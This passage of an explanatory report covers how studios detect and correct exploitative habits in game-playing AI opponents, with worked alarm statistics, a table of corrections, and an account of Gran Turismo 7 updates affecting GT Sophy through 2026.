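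2% + 3 × 0.14% = 2.42%

The studio expects 200 repetitive matches per batch, and the alarm sounds at 243. Chance alone will set it off about once in 600 batches. The alarm is almost certain to sound if the true rate rises to 3%, but has only about a 68% chance of sounding in each batch if the rate rises to 2.5%.

Shūkai's average of 685,000 matches a day would fill 68 batches of 10,000, so a game of that size would have a false alarm roughly every nine days. An exploit that affects only one ninja is a bigger problem. If that ninja appears in one match in 400 and all its matches become repetitive, the overall rate rises from 2% to just over 2.2%, and most batches would not trigger an alarm. The table gives the limits for other ways of grouping the matches.

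| Matches in the group | Number | Three-standard-error limit |
|---|---|---|
| One batch, all ninjas | 10,000 | 2.42% |
| One day, all ninjas | 685,000 | 2.05% |
| One day, one ninja | 1,700 | 3.0% |

The daily total would reveal the exploit but not which ninja was responsible. An alarm for each ninja would identify the one responsible on the first day. But with 400 alarms, at least one would go off by chance on more than half of all days. Raising the limit to four standard errors, or about 3.4% for each ninja, would reduce false alarms to roughly one a month.

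These figures assume that matches are independent and that the normal rate is steady, but neither assumption quite holds. One player who fights the agent thirty times in an evening adds thirty similar matches, and a school holiday brings in more beginners. A studio would do better to measure how much the rate varied over several ordinary weeks, and to widen the limit if it varied more than the formula predicts. It should also check some of the matches behind the 2%, because the alarm will treat any exploit already in them as normal.

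By the same calculation, the first stage of a release has to last about a day and a half for a new agent that plays 1% of 685,000 daily matches to reach 10,000 matches. During that time, the other 99% of matches still use the old version.

### How a patch can break an unchanged agent

A balance patch, which adjusts the strength of characters or moves, can cause unwanted behavior in an agent even when developers have not changed the agent itself.

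Say the fighter chooses the kick 86% of the time at close range and 5% of the time from far away. The kick knocks the opponent a long way back, so the next choice is a distant one, and a second kick rarely follows. Players then complain about being thrown across the stage, and a designer halves the knock-back. Now the opponent lands within close range, where the fighter prefers to kick again. The average number of kicks in a row goes from

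1 / (1 − 0.05) = 1.05 to 1 / (1 − 0.86) = 7.1

The policy is exactly the same. The patch has only changed how often the fighter finds itself at close range after a kick.

A patch can also weaken the block that used to punish the kick, so the fighter kicks as often as before but wins far more. It can also give a skill a much longer waiting time than any in the network's training, with results that are hard to predict. Shūkai's network performed well with unfamiliar ninjas, which may give it some protection, but that doesn't show how it would handle familiar ninjas whose moves have changed.

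The studio should therefore run the agent's automated tests before every balance patch, including patches that don't mention the agent. After the patch, it can compare how often the agent and human players use the kick. If both use it much more, the move has probably become too strong for everyone. If only the agent does, as in the knock-back example, the developers should look at how the new rules interact with its policy.

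### Shūkai's live record

Zhang and colleagues report more live results for their agent, Shūkai, than Sony or EA have for theirs. Their 30-day results come from a sample of 40 million matches out of more than 500 million. The game's ratings run from 0 to 2599. Shūkai's beginner version serves players rated up to 600, its intermediate version those from 600 to 999, and its advanced version those from 999 to 1299.

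The beginner version's Elo rating fell by 9%, which is noticeable but not dramatic. Its initial rating was above the range it served. If it started at 650, it lost about 58 points and would now win about 42% of matches against a player it used to beat half the time. With 40 million matches, luck is unlikely to explain the fall, though players may simply have learned Shūkai's habits.

The paper contradicts itself about the advanced version. A figure caption has the rating holding steady, while the main text has it increasing.

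That discrepancy matters because a steady rating needs no action, but a rising one might. A rising rating might only mean that the best players had passed 1299 and stopped meeting the agent, which left it with weaker opponents. It could also mean that the agent had a trick that was working better and better, perhaps after a balance patch. Move shares from the same 30 days could show which explanation is right, but ratings can't. Zhang and colleagues also write that the advanced version ended within 10% of the highest player rating, which they take as a sign that it was still beatable, but an agent using an exploit can be beatable too.

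### Corrections, from quickest to slowest

When an alarm turns out to be real, the studio can start with small, reversible fixes and leave slow, risky ones for later. The times in the table are rough guesses for the kicking fighter.

| Correction | Time needed | Main risk | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level settings | Hours | The habit remains in a weaker opponent | Win rates at each rating |
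| Action mask | A day or two | Another move replaces the kick | Move shares with the mask on |
| Change to the game | Several days | New exploits for people and agents | Automated tests, then playtesters |
| Earlier agent or scripted AI | Hours, if one is ready | Old faults return | Matches in the current version of the game |
| Retraining | A week or more | New habits in any situation | The whole pre-release check |

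Level settings like Shūkai's are numbers, so developers can change them quickly. A slower fighter will still kick, but fewer players will lose to it while the developers look for the cause. The studio can also make players meet the agent less often. Cutting its share of matches from 40% to 10%, for example, would remove three-quarters of the affected matches. Players might wait longer for an opponent, so the studio should check waiting times as well as win rates.

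An action mask takes longer because someone has to write the rule and test it. The fighter must always have at least one sensible move left, and it must not start repeating the jab instead of the kick. Once the mask passes the automated tests, the studio can apply it to a random half of live matches. Suppose 4% of 5,000 matches without the mask are repetitive, compared with 2% of 5,000 with it. The difference is almost six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. A busy weekend can't explain it either, because both halves ran at the same time.

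When people can also use an exploit, such as a kick that makes the character invulnerable, the studio should change the game. The change affects every player and, like any balance patch, could create another exploit. The studio should therefore rerun the tests for any agent that uses or faces the move, and playtesters should try the old exploit by hand.

Returning to an earlier agent can be as quick as changing a setting, but it comes later in the order because it changes the fighter's behaviour in every match, including the many that were fine. The old agent also learned an older version of the game, so the studio has to test it with any ninjas and moves added since. Scripted AI is a more predictable substitute, but only if developers have kept it working. Gran Turismo 7 has one available because players can already choose it in Quick Race.

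Severity can override this order. If the fighter has become invulnerable, the studio should replace it first and diagnose the fault afterwards.

Retraining can address faults caused by the reward or the training opponents, which changing settings cannot. It is slow, because the studio must diagnose the fault and check the new agent as well as train it, and Shūkai's training run alone took 78 hours. If one retrained agent doesn't show the fault, that doesn't prove the fault is gone, just as a new search couldn't prove that a hockey goalie was fixed. The retrained agent should therefore start with a small share of matches, as a new one would.

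Quick corrections are worth making even when retraining is unavoidable. Say the exploit affects 1,700 matches a day and a retrained agent is ten days away. If the studio does nothing in the meantime, 17,000 matches go wrong. If it cuts the agent's share of matches by three-quarters after the first day, the total is

1,700 + 9 × 425 = 5,525

If it also adds an effective mask from the third day, the total is 2,125.

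### Gran Turismo 7 update 1.66

Polyphony Digital changed the Power Pack's rivals in update 1.66, a week after the pack went on sale. *Gran Turismo 7 Update 1.660/1.66 Brings Various Adjustments* (Co, 2025) dates the update to 11 December 2025. Polyphony Digital's *Update Details (1.66)* has one line on the Power Pack: "Updated the game balance and behaviour of Rival Cars in the race events."

"Behaviour" probably refers to how Sophy drives, because Sophy drives the rivals in every Power Pack race. But the line doesn't mention Sophy or specify whether Polyphony retrained it, changed a setting or restricted some action. The speed of the update doesn't rule out retraining, since Sony AI had retrained Sophy within a week in 2021, but adjusting the cars would have been much easier.

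*Surprise Gran Turismo 7 Update Brings Bugfixes and Power Pack Rebalancing*, a report on the fan site GTPlanet, describes changes found in a quick look at the game. The players' cars had new power, weight and performance ratings across the Power Pack. Some rival cars seemed different too, and a very fast Hyundai Elantra in a race at Willow Springs had become easier to beat.

| Change in update 1.66 | What changed | Source |
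|---|---|---|
| "Behaviour of Rival Cars" | Probably the agent | Official notes |
| Power, weight and ratings of players' cars | Cars | GTPlanet's inspection |
| A more beatable Elantra | The agent, the car or both | GTPlanet's inspection |
| A new results screen in the Power Pack | Event presentation | GTPlanet's inspection |
| Altered engine or suspension physics for six cars | Cars | Official notes |
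| The game ignores downshifts at extremely high engine speed | The game's physics | Official notes |

Changes to the players' cars matter because the choice of car sets the difficulty. A player can take a slower car in return for more credits, according to DRIVEN Car Guide's *Game review*. If a change makes the player's car 1% quicker on an 80-second lap, a rival that drives exactly as before falls about four seconds behind in five laps, and the player may well conclude that the AI has become worse.

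GTPlanet editor Famine opened a forum thread on the report, where players disagreed about the result. One, who always used the hardest setting, had enjoyed rivals that "stuck like glue" but was now four seconds a lap faster than them at Trial Mountain. Another left every rival behind within a lap at Autopolis, but had never driven that race before the update. A third thought the rivals made slower starts. That player finished second on the first attempt and took pole position on the next after working out what the race required, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

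Another player no longer needed to cut corners and ram other cars to win one race at Fuji, but complained that Sophy was "just as reliant on divebomb ramming" as ever. A divebomb is a very late attempt to pass on the inside of a corner, which often ends in contact.

These are anecdotes from a few enthusiasts in different cars on different tracks. They justify investigating starts and collisions, but they don't establish that Sophy became slower or that it rams people more than a human would. Polyphony could check by racing the old and new agents in both the old and new cars. If the new agent is slower than the old one in the old cars, the agent has changed. Counting collisions per lap in the same races would test the complaint about ramming. Players can't easily run this comparison because the update replaces the old version.

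The downshift change is easier to interpret because it corrected an exploit. Some players had been shifting down rapidly through the gears at very high engine speeds to help slow the car, which saved time in some time trials. Polyphony fixed this in the physics. GTPlanet tried the trick after the update and found that the engine still over-revved a little, but the change did seem to curb repeated downshifts. Six cars also have new physics, and if Sophy drives any of them with an unchanged policy, it will be controlling a car that behaves differently from the one it trained in.

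According to the same report, players who were in the middle of an endurance race when the update arrived could resume from an automatic save, possibly with slightly different cars. One race could therefore contain laps from both versions, so monitoring telemetry would have to record the version for each lap rather than each race.

### Updates in 2026

The next few sets of notes show no comparable change to the rivals. Polyphony Digital's *Update Notice (1.67)* lists nothing for the Power Pack. Polyphony Digital's *Update Notice (1.68)* adds a ghost of the player's best lap during practice and a retry option in the final race. Both make the events easier without changing Sophy, so a studio that looked only at how many players eventually won could wrongly conclude that the agent had become weaker. In April, PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 update 1.69 available today* (2026) announced weekly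 rewards for completing Power Pack races. These could attract less experienced drivers and lower the average result, even with the same agent.

The notes for 1.67 and 1.68 also contain an entry for various other issues, so a small unlisted change is possible. The feature list for version 1.72, released on 15 October 2026, in Gameblog's *Gran Turismo 7 déploie sa plus grande mise à jour jusqu'à présent* includes new cars, a circuit and events but no change to Sophy.

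Harrison-Lord (2026), in *Gran Turismo 7’s next Spec IV update includes seven cars*, lists "updated GT Sophy AI" among the features of the second part of the Spec IV update, due on 10 December 2026. *Gran Turismo 7 reveals huge free Spec IV update* (2026) also mentions a tougher difficulty tier that shares the Power Pack's name. The tier may satisfy players who found update 1.66 too easy, though the added difficulty could come from faster rival cars rather than a different Sophy.
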